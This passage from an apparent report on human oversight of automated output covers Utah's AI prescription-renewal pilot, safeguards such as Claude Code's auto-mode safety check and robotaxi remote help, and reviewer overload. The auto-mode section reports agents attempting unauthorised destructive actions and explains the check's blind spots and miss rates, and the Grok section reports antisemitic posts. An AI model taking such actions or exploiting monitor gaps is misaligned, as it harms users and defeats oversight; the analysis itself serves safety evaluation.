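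| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250 patients are a total across all drugs, with no minimum for each drug or drug class. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the system but sets no minimum rate of agreement. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be about 100 patients' renewals instead of 1,000. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) supports the stricter version, since it says that phase two requires clinician review soon after the prescription is issued.

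A similar Utah pilot, in which Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines, does have pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce says physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first mark allows at most four disagreements. By chance, a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 1.5%, which meets the 98% standard, would fail nearly a third of the time.

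In May 2026, the state published Doctronic's results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then looked at these cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

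The 97% is generous because only cases that the first physician questioned went to a second, who could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% mark, though the two pilots may define agreement differently. The sample was also small, and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

The system passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it was too cautious in 31% of them. Without routine review, physicians would still handle more than a quarter of requests unless Doctronic made the system less cautious. Out of 100 renewal requests, the system would approve 72, including about two for which both physicians would have wanted more information.

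That doesn't mean two patients would come to harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians can agree and both be wrong. The clinicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way to notice. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to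 require access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

### What the first 250 patients can show

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason to continue phase one, but not to move to phase three. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

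If physicians noticed every harmful renewal and found none among the first 250 patients, the rate of harmful renewals would probably be below 1.2%. If they also found none among the next 1,000, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. This would be useful evidence that the system handles ordinary cases well.

A sample of 250 patients would provide much less information about any particular drug. Spread evenly over 191 drugs, it would include little more than one patient per drug, and in practice common drugs will make up most of it. The list includes vitamin D as well as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a wrong renewal can do far more harm. Under the hold-or-release rule, blood thinners should stay under review for longer. Setting a minimum number of patients for each drug class would help, although even 250 per class would provide little information about rare drug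 interactions.

An early sample can also miss harm that develops slowly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to automating renewals, which it says require reassessment to adjust doses and watch for side effects. A physician who approves a reasonable-looking renewal in March can't know whether the patient will still be on the wrong dose in December. Somebody would have to follow the patients for months after their renewals to find out.

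The system may also change after physicians have checked it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. Tuning may help patients, but more doubtful cases would then go through without a physician checking them first, and the earlier results came from the more cautious version. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned that vendors may make significant changes to an approved tool without the same scrutiny.

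Phase three might be slow to detect such a change. Suppose the system approves 1,000 renewals a month and an update raises the share of faulty ones to 3%. Physicians who review 5% would see 50 renewals. If they catch 60% of the faulty renewals they review, they would have about a 60% chance of noticing at least one in the first month. About 30 faulty renewals would have gone out by the end of that month. Returning to full review for a few hundred patients after each major update would catch many of the faulty renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

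In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but the pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after its launch. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to another 12, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past October. Utah is also expanding the wider programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state is bringing in outside evaluators.

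## Safeguards for output that goes live at once

If the Utah pilot reaches its third phase, most renewals will go to the pharmacy before any physician sees them. An operator who releases output this way has six main methods of limiting the harm from mistakes. The table lists them in the order they act, with the rough speed of each.

| Safeguard | How fast it acts | What it catches | What it misses |
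|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the system may say or do | At once | Anything outside the limits, whatever the cause | Harm within the limits |
| Automated check on each output | Up to a few seconds | Faults of the kinds its designers expected | Faults that look normal or depend on facts the check lacks |
| Short delay buffer | Seconds | Faults that a watcher recognises immediately | Anything that takes thought |
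| Human help on request | Seconds, if someone is free | Cases the system recognises as doubtful | Confident mistakes, and sudden surges of requests |
| Stop control | Minutes to hours, including the time to notice | Later outputs | Everything already released |
| Correction or withdrawal | Minutes to days | Harm that has not happened yet | Harm that nobody can undo |

### Limits set in advance

A limit works without anyone judging each output. A customer-service agent that can't refund more than $100 can't issue a $5,000 refund because of a bug, a misunderstanding or a persuasive customer. It can still make a hundred wrong refunds of $99 unless the operator also limits the daily total.

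Financial markets have long relied on such limits, because trading programs send orders far faster than anyone could approve them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or whose price or size suggests an error. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their programs send. It also requires a throttle that disables a program after it has repeated its strategy a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

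People at a trading firm therefore choose the limits beforehand and decide afterwards whether to restart a program. Under the EU rules they can also let a blocked order through, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the firm's risk managers have verified it. They don't look at the thousands of orders that stay within the limits.

A limit is a safeguard only if it can block output that exceeds it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the American broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but according to the SEC, Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop the orders.

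AI operators can set the same kinds of limit on how much an agent spends, how many messages it sends and which files it can open. Limits on speech are harder to define. An operator can confine a chatbot to approved answers, but a model may follow an instruction such as "never give medical advice" loosely or not at all. A separate program that withholds a payment tool from the model is a firmer limit than an instruction not to use it.

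### Auto mode, an automated check

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses an automated check where fixed limits would be too crude. For example, deleting a file may be what the user wants or a disaster, depending on the file and the request. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

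Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions, of which only the third goes through the check. The first is reading and searching files, which goes ahead immediately because it changes nothing. The second is editing files inside the user's project, which also goes ahead immediately because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. The third is everything else, including commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Users can exempt narrow kinds of command from the check, such as tidying the layout of code, but auto mode suspends broad exemptions, such as permission to run any Python script, because a script can do almost anything.

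A language model then checks each remaining action before it runs. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks it again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent attempted a dangerous action that the user had not authorised.

| | Sound actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
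|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut false rejections from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since given the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work, so the current miss rate may be lower.

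The check has more than 20 default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting code or passwords from unknown sources, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. In one case that informed the rules, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In another case, inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to end processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training runs on hundreds of chips.

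In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared work, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks for a proposed code change to be "cleaned up" has not necessarily agreed to erase its history. Requiring clearer evidence of consent would catch more of these cases, but it would also block work that users had plainly asked for.

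The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. It also doesn't receive the text of web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain malicious instructions. As a result, if the agent deletes "job abc123", the check can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead.

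These cut-offs rarely interrupt sound work by accident. At a false rejection rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 sound actions on average to reach 20 blocks, and three unrelated false blocks in a row would be extremely rare. The cut-offs are weaker protection against an agent that keeps trying dangerous actions. If the check missed 17% of such attempts independently, there would be a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) that at least one of the first three got through. The real chance may be lower, because repeated attempts at the same action would probably get the same result. Once Claude Code returns to manual approval, safety again depends on users, who caught few dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, although three blocks in a row should make them more suspicious.

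### What the field comparison shows

Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3% of sessions) than in auto mode (2.4%). All of these sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

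This was not a randomised trial, and users may have kept manual approval for their riskier work. Auto mode was also still optional, so the people who switched it on may have been more experienced.

Comparing only flagged sessions could also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. A trial would assign users to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

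The comparison does suggest that auto mode did not cause widespread serious harm in the sessions Anthropic examined. Together with the tester experiment, this makes auto mode a reasonable default for people who would otherwise click through prompts. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers rely on. It also says auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

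### Delay buffers

A short delay gives a person time to intervene. Live radio and television programmes often go out several seconds late, so an operator with a "dump" button can cut the sound or picture before it reaches the audience. Unlike in pre-release review, the programme goes out if the operator does nothing.

The operator has to recognise the fault and react within those few seconds. That is realistic for a swear word but not for a false statistic. Operators can miss even an obvious danger. In September 2012, Fox News put helicopter pictures of a car chase in Arizona on a five-second delay and still broadcast the driver's suicide, which the network blamed on human error. A longer delay gives the operator more time, but viewers may hear the news elsewhere first.

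A buffer suits an AI newsreader or commentary, because one person can watch a programme that thousands of people hear. It works badly for private chats, because each would need its own watcher. It is more practical when the user who gave an agent its task can act as the watcher. If the agent waits 30 seconds before sending each email, the user can cancel one addressed to the wrong person, but only if they are looking at the time.

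### Checking text while it streams

Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. This makes an automated check harder, because the reader can see the beginning before the model has written the end.

Suppose a model writes a 300-word reply at 30 words a second, and a check takes one second. If the operator checks the whole reply first, the reader sees nothing for 11 seconds. If the operator checks each block of 30 words as it is finished, the first words appear after about two seconds, but the check can't take later blocks into account. It might approve "Give two tablets every four hours" before a later block reveals that the patient is three years old. It can also wrongly reject a block that quotes a dangerous instruction when the next block warns against following it.

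Each new check can cover everything written so far, so it may catch the problem at the seventh block, when six blocks are already on the screen. The software can remove them, but someone may already have read or copied the text.

Most people read at about four words a second, far more slowly than the model writes. Eight seconds into the reply, the model has written 240 words and the reader has read about 25. An operator can therefore display the text at reading speed while the check runs ahead. Speech allows even more time, because a voice needs about two minutes to say 300 words. The system could check the complete text while the voice is on the second or third sentence, and stop the voice before it reaches a fault near the end.

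None of this helps when another program receives the text, because a program can use the first block immediately. Operators should check the whole output before the program receives it. They should also check each of an agent's commands as a whole, which adds little delay because a command normally takes effect only once it is complete.

### Human help on request

A robotaxi drives itself and contacts a remote worker when it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure. The worker answers a question or suggests a path, but the car's software still decides what to do.

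Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one worker for every 43 vehicles. The fleet served six US cities at the time. By August, Waymo was operating in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the worker and vehicle counts are probably out of date. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that workers answer the cars' requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of these requests before an answer arrives.

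If each answer takes a worker 30 seconds, 70 workers can give 8,400 an hour, or nearly three per vehicle. The real limit is unknown, because Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose this. It also reported average one-way connection delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, though these matter much less than the time a car waits for a free worker.

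Companies also give these workers different powers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that staff at the driverless-truck company Aurora can only advise, and that a truck will pull off the road safely if nobody answers. In letters to the same senator, May Mobility says its staff can approve manoeuvres that its vehicles propose but may not make on their own, which is close to pre-release review, and Tesla says its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. None of these arrangements requires someone to watch every vehicle, so a small team can support a large fleet.

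The method fails when a car's software makes a mistake with high confidence, because the car doesn't request help. It can also fail when the person who responds gives a bad answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus while the bus had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. All the companies had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

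### The San Francisco blackout

Requests for help can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but the requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

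San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Emergency workers who tried to contact robotaxi companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*).

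A team sized for an ordinary day can't handle such a surge. If 1,500 cars request help at the same moment and 70 workers take 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits nearly 11 minutes. In a blackout, that car may then reach another dark traffic signal and request help again. The Erlang C model would not predict this because it assumes that requests arrive independently, and here one event caused them all.

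Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. It now sends cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions with less help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and can make fewer cars available when they are overloaded. An operator of AI agents could similarly start fewer tasks when too many agents are waiting for answers.

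California has set deadlines for reaching a person. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Under a stricter law signed in September 2026, companies must have enough remote staff from July 2028 to respond immediately to every request for support, unless the phone network fails, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). If the state enforces this strictly, companies will have to staff for the next blackout, not just the average day, or build cars that need less help during one.

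### How much goes out before a stop

A stop control prevents only later outputs. The number released in the meantime is:

output rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

The table applies this to three systems. The first two rates are invented, and the third is ChatGPT's approximate message rate in mid-2025.

| System | Stopped after 10 seconds | After 10 minutes | After 16 hours |
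|---|---|---|---|
| Agent taking one action every 10 seconds | 1 | 60 | 5,760 |
| Company chatbot sending 1,000 replies an hour | 3 | 167 | 16,000 |
| Service sending 29,000 replies a second | 290,000 | 17 million | 1.7 billion |

Only some of these outputs would be faulty. Suppose an update makes 2% of replies faulty, and one in 100 readers who receive a faulty reply complains. On average, 100 faulty replies go out before the first complaint, however fast the system runs. The company chatbot takes five hours to send them, while the largest service takes a fifth of a second. If staff then need 30 minutes to stop the system, the chatbot sends ten more faulty replies and the large service sends about a million. A small operator therefore gains most from finding faults sooner, for example by reading a random sample of replies, and a large operator gains most from stopping the system faster.

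In practice, nobody would shut down a large service over one complaint, so its staff also need a way to tell whether complaints reflect a real fault. Automatic stops, such as the EU's trading throttle and Claude Code's cut-off after three blocks, avoid some of the delay because they don't wait for a person to notice a fault. Sending an update to 1% of users first cuts the number of faulty outputs during the same delay by 99%.

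Stopping can also do harm. A chatbot can go silent, but a robotaxi that halts in a traffic lane blocks the road. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. California's rules now give companies two minutes to send their cars the instruction to leave an area that emergency officials have closed, though the cars can take longer to get out. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The operator should decide in advance what a safe stop is and practise it.

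After stopping the system, the operator has to deal with the outputs that people have already received, which requires a record of who received what. A company that logs only the number of replies can't contact the customers who received the wrong price. Deleting a false post protects people who haven't seen it, but those who have seen it need a correction. Some actions can't be undone by either deletion or correction. After Knight Capital's 45 minutes of erroneous trading, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the others.

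### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes in its replies, which no person had checked.

xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that, by xAI's account, the bot then drew on existing posts by users even when they contained extremist views.

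The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These causes could all have contributed, and xAI's account comes from the company responsible.

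The faulty update ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI then froze Grok's public account but left private chats running. Just after 6 p.m. that day, Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that the company was still working to remove some of Grok's posts.

Several of the safeguards could not have prevented this. xAI had put limits on Grok's speech in its instructions, and the update changed those instructions, so the limits failed when the bot did. Help on request would not have worked, because nothing would have led Grok to flag its replies as doubtful. A person with a dump button would have needed to read every reply on a busy account. The stop control worked, but only after 16 hours.

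An automated check on each finished reply is the safeguard most likely to have acted in time, provided it ran separately from the instructions that changed. Such a check can easily recognise open praise of Hitler, though it would probably have missed some of the subtler tropes. xAI apparently agreed, since it announced that evening that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

The check could also have shortened the 16 hours. Suppose Grok posts 1,000 replies an hour and the check normally blocks one in 10,000, or about one every ten hours. If the update raised the share to one in 100, the check would block about ten replies in the first hour. An automatic rule triggered by that increase could have frozen the account before midnight, even if the check missed half of the offensive posts.

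## How review breaks down as volume grows

An operator who keeps human review can still release outputs that nobody has properly checked. If the number of outputs grows faster than the reviewers' available time, outputs must wait longer or reviewers must spend less time on each. Reviewers may also start to approve by habit, managers may exempt more outputs from review, or the operator may limit how many outputs come in.

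### Naito's model

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the problem with a simple model. *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs to check one properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Reviewers can check everything properly only while:

V × L ≤ C

In the queueing examples, a team with too much work built up an endless backlog. In Naito's model, reviewers can avoid a backlog by hurrying, so the institution still approves outputs on time, but the review becomes a formality.

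Naito assumes that the review load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount. At 30% a year, the load is 3.7 times as large after five years and almost 14 times after ten. A team that adds 15% of its original size each year is only 1.75 times as large after five years and 2.5 times after ten.

The load must eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity the team has at first. Let *s* be capacity divided by load at the start, *g* the annual growth of the load, and *a* the capacity added each year as a share of the original. After *t* years, the load exceeds capacity if (1 + g)^t is greater than s × (1 + at). Taking logarithms, this happens when the following expression is above zero:

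t × ln(1 + g) − ln(s) − ln(1 + at)

The expression starts at −ln(s), which is negative because the team has spare capacity. Its first term grows linearly with time and its last only logarithmically, so it must eventually become positive. Because its graph curves upwards throughout, it crosses zero only once, and the team never catches up after that.

If capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling it delays the overload by ln(2)/ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of the load. At 30% growth, that is 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay the overload by only 11.4 years. The table shows how long different teams could keep up if their load grew by 30% a year.

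| What the team does | Starts with twice the capacity it needs | Starts with ten times the capacity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Doubles its capacity at once | 5.3 years | 11.4 years |
| Adds 15% of its original capacity each year | 4.7 years | 12.9 years |
| Halves the growth of the load to 15% | 5.0 years | 16.5 years |
| Stops the growth | No limit | No limit |

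Doubling capacity gives each team another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles whatever time a team has left, so it helps most when the team acts early.

### Where the model applies

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it can't reliably predict when a particular institution will fail. In Naito's simulation, hiring and training alone kept up for a median of five years, but that result depends on the ranges of growth rates Naito assumed.

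The assumption of steady compound growth may be too pessimistic. Naito cites research in which scientists who adopted language models produced 24–89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. Each adopter's output jumps only once, so growth could slow once most scientists use the models. Review capacity might also grow each year. If better tools let reviewers check 30% more outputs annually without missing more faults, a load growing at the same rate would never overtake them.

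The model's most restrictive assumption is that the institution doesn't control how much work it receives. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals take submissions from anyone, and AI lets each person submit more. Naito excludes medical staff who use AI to help diagnose their own patients, because the number of cases depends on the hospital. By the same reasoning, the model doesn't fit the hospitals that chose to draft a reply to every message, since their managers could prevent overload by switching off the drafts. A public chatbot fits the model partly, because users decide how many questions to ask but the company can limit the number.

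Requiring review by law doesn't remove the problem. Naito points out that rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act specify what human overseers must be able to do, but not how their capacity should keep pace with volume.

### Does better AI need less checking?

The obvious reply to Naito, that AI systems need less checking as they make fewer mistakes, holds if the fault rate falls faster than the volume rises and the reviewers stay alert. The table shows an invented case in which neither happens.

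| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Fault rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Faulty outputs | 100 | 500 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Faults stopped | 60 | 100 |
| Faults released | 40 | 400 |

If an AI system's volume grows from 10,000 outputs to 100,000 while its fault rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, and the share of faults that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%, the number of faulty outputs released rises from 40 to 400. Nearly half of that increase would occur even if reviewers still caught 60% of faults, because 200 would still get through. At a 20% catch rate, the fault rate would have to fall to 0.05% to keep the number released at 40.

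The fall in the catch rate is an assumption, but the experiments on rare faults and long sessions make some fall plausible. Such a fall could cancel out the benefit of a better model even if volume stayed the same. With 10,000 outputs, a fault rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 20%, reviewers would still release 40 faults.

However, the risk to each recipient hasn't changed, because four in every 1,000 outputs are still faulty and get through. Naito argues that in fields where mistakes do severe harm, the total number of mistakes matters more than the rate. For example, if AI triples the applications to a drug regulator and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. This argument is strong when the extra outputs add little value, but weaker when they help people who would otherwise get nothing, such as patients whose messages nobody answers, because the operator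 then has to weigh the extra faults against the extra help.

Naito also rejects using AI to check AI, arguing that somebody must verify the checker. But a person can do that by testing it on a few hundred planted errors instead of verifying every decision, and the number of tests needed doesn't grow with the volume of outputs. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check also caught many more of the dangerous commands than people did. Naito's objection is more convincing for rare disasters, which a few hundred tests may not cover, and for cases where the law makes a person answerable for each decision.

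### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence that reviewers approve more when they have less time comes from patent examination and predates generative AI. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to the legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman. The patent office sets the hours partly by an examiner's grade, so each promotion reduces the time allowed per application, and a series of promotions roughly halves it.

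In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using about 1.4 million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Frakes and Wasserman also found evidence that the extra patents were of below-average quality, so the examiners were not simply getting better at recognising good inventions.

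Senior examiners might also grant more patents because they are less familiar with recent science or more sympathetic to applicants. Both changes would probably be gradual, whereas the allotted hours drop at each promotion. In a comment to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) therefore compared grant rates across years of experience within each grade as well as between grades. The comparison makes lack of time the most likely explanation, although a promotion can change other parts of the job.

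An AI operator can't use the finding to estimate how many more errors a reviewer would miss with one minute less per item, because patent examiners spend hours searching for earlier inventions, while a clinician may need two minutes to review a draft reply. But examiners have to find reasons to refuse an application, so they are likely to grant it if they run out of time before finding any. Any review in which approval is the default, including a user's review of a coding agent's permission prompts, has the same weakness.

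### arXiv's delays and limits

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteers to check each submission before it appears. They check that a paper meets basic scholarly standards and belongs in its category, not that its results are right. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions for three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. If growth stayed at 40%, doubling the number of moderators would buy only about two years.

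Submissions also create work beyond the checks. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. The resulting backlog also harms careful authors, because good papers can wait days or weeks. Some editions of Wikipedia have had even longer backlogs, but mostly because they had too few willing volunteers.

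arXiv responded by restricting what people may submit. Under a rule in *Attention Authors* (2025), review articles and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review at a journal or conference. The Decoder reports that authors need to show proof of acceptance, and that AI had generated many of the papers behind the change. This moved much of the checking to journals and conferences, whose reviewers may be just as busy.

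In 2026, arXiv added more rules. According to Gault, it has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author since January, and in May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-generated work. Since 1 October, it has limited each researcher to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris calls this limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

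The author cap didn't immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. That is 4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of data is too little to show whether growth has slowed.

A limit per person can't stop total submissions from growing as more people submit. If 21,000 researchers each submitted two papers a month, they would nearly match October's total without breaking the rule. The limit should still free up moderators' time if a few authors account for much of the poor work, and it divides that time more fairly among authors.

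Authors may also respond to a monthly limit by putting more into each paper. Gault reports that arXiv had seen more "salami" papers, in which researchers divide one study into several articles. A limit discourages this splitting, but a combined paper takes longer to check. In Naito's terms, *V* falls while *L* rises, so the load falls by less than the number of papers does.

Naito therefore proposes scoring submissions by features that anyone can count, such as words, references or patent claims. A submission with a high score would require some of a verified person's time instead of a fee. Naito shows that waiting at an office could meet this requirement but doesn't recommend it as it stands. People also adapt to such scores. Naito notes that after the European Patent Office began charging extra in 2008 for applications with many claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth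 of protection. In the simulation, the score was worth having only if authors took more than about six years to learn to evade it. A language model could probably help them learn much sooner.

### Japan's extra patent applications

A surge in submissions doesn't always reach the reviewers. According to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026), patent applications rose from 30,507 in November 2025 to 82,188 in December. The office gives no cause, but Naito cites a Japanese trade publication that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

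Requests for examination rose far less. Applicants made 19,914 in December, only 6% more than a year earlier, and the total for 2025 was slightly lower than for 2024. In Japan, an examiner reviews an application only after the applicant requests an examination, which they can do up to three years after filing. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* also describes a 17% rise in applications in 2025 but no major change in how long applicants waited for an examiner's first response.

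The extra work may not have arrived yet. The office received about 51,600 more applications in December than in the previous December. In 2024, it received roughly three examination requests for every four applications. If the extra applications follow that pattern, they will eventually add about 38,000 requests, or two months of normal work.

Many of the applicants may never request an examination. Naito gives the fee as 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim, so an application with ten claims costs 178,000 yen to examine. Someone using AI to file a hundred speculative applications would have to decide which ones were worth that much. AI operators can also require a request first. For example, a hospital could have the software write a draft only when a clinician asks for one, which would keep unwanted drafts out of the review queue.

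### Approval by habit and wider exemptions

It is harder to measure whether growing volume leads people to approve by habit. Naito collects several signs that reviewers are not looking closely. About one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 by two computing conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that probably don't exist. In the US state of Georgia, a trial judge issued an order that relied on invented cases cited by a lawyer. An appeals court later overturned the order.

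Checking whether a reference exists usually takes a minute or two, so probably nobody tried in these cases. But reviewers have rarely checked every reference, even when they had fewer papers to read. Without comparable figures for earlier years, we can't tell how much of the problem comes from overload. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell within a session, which is more direct evidence of habit, though it comes from a long run of prompts, not growth in volume over months or years.

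Reviewers can also hand their task to an AI system. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another AI conference. An editor who receives three reviews of a paper may believe that three people have read it when only two have. An AI review can be useful, but the editor needs to know about it, because two reviews from the same model may miss the same faults.

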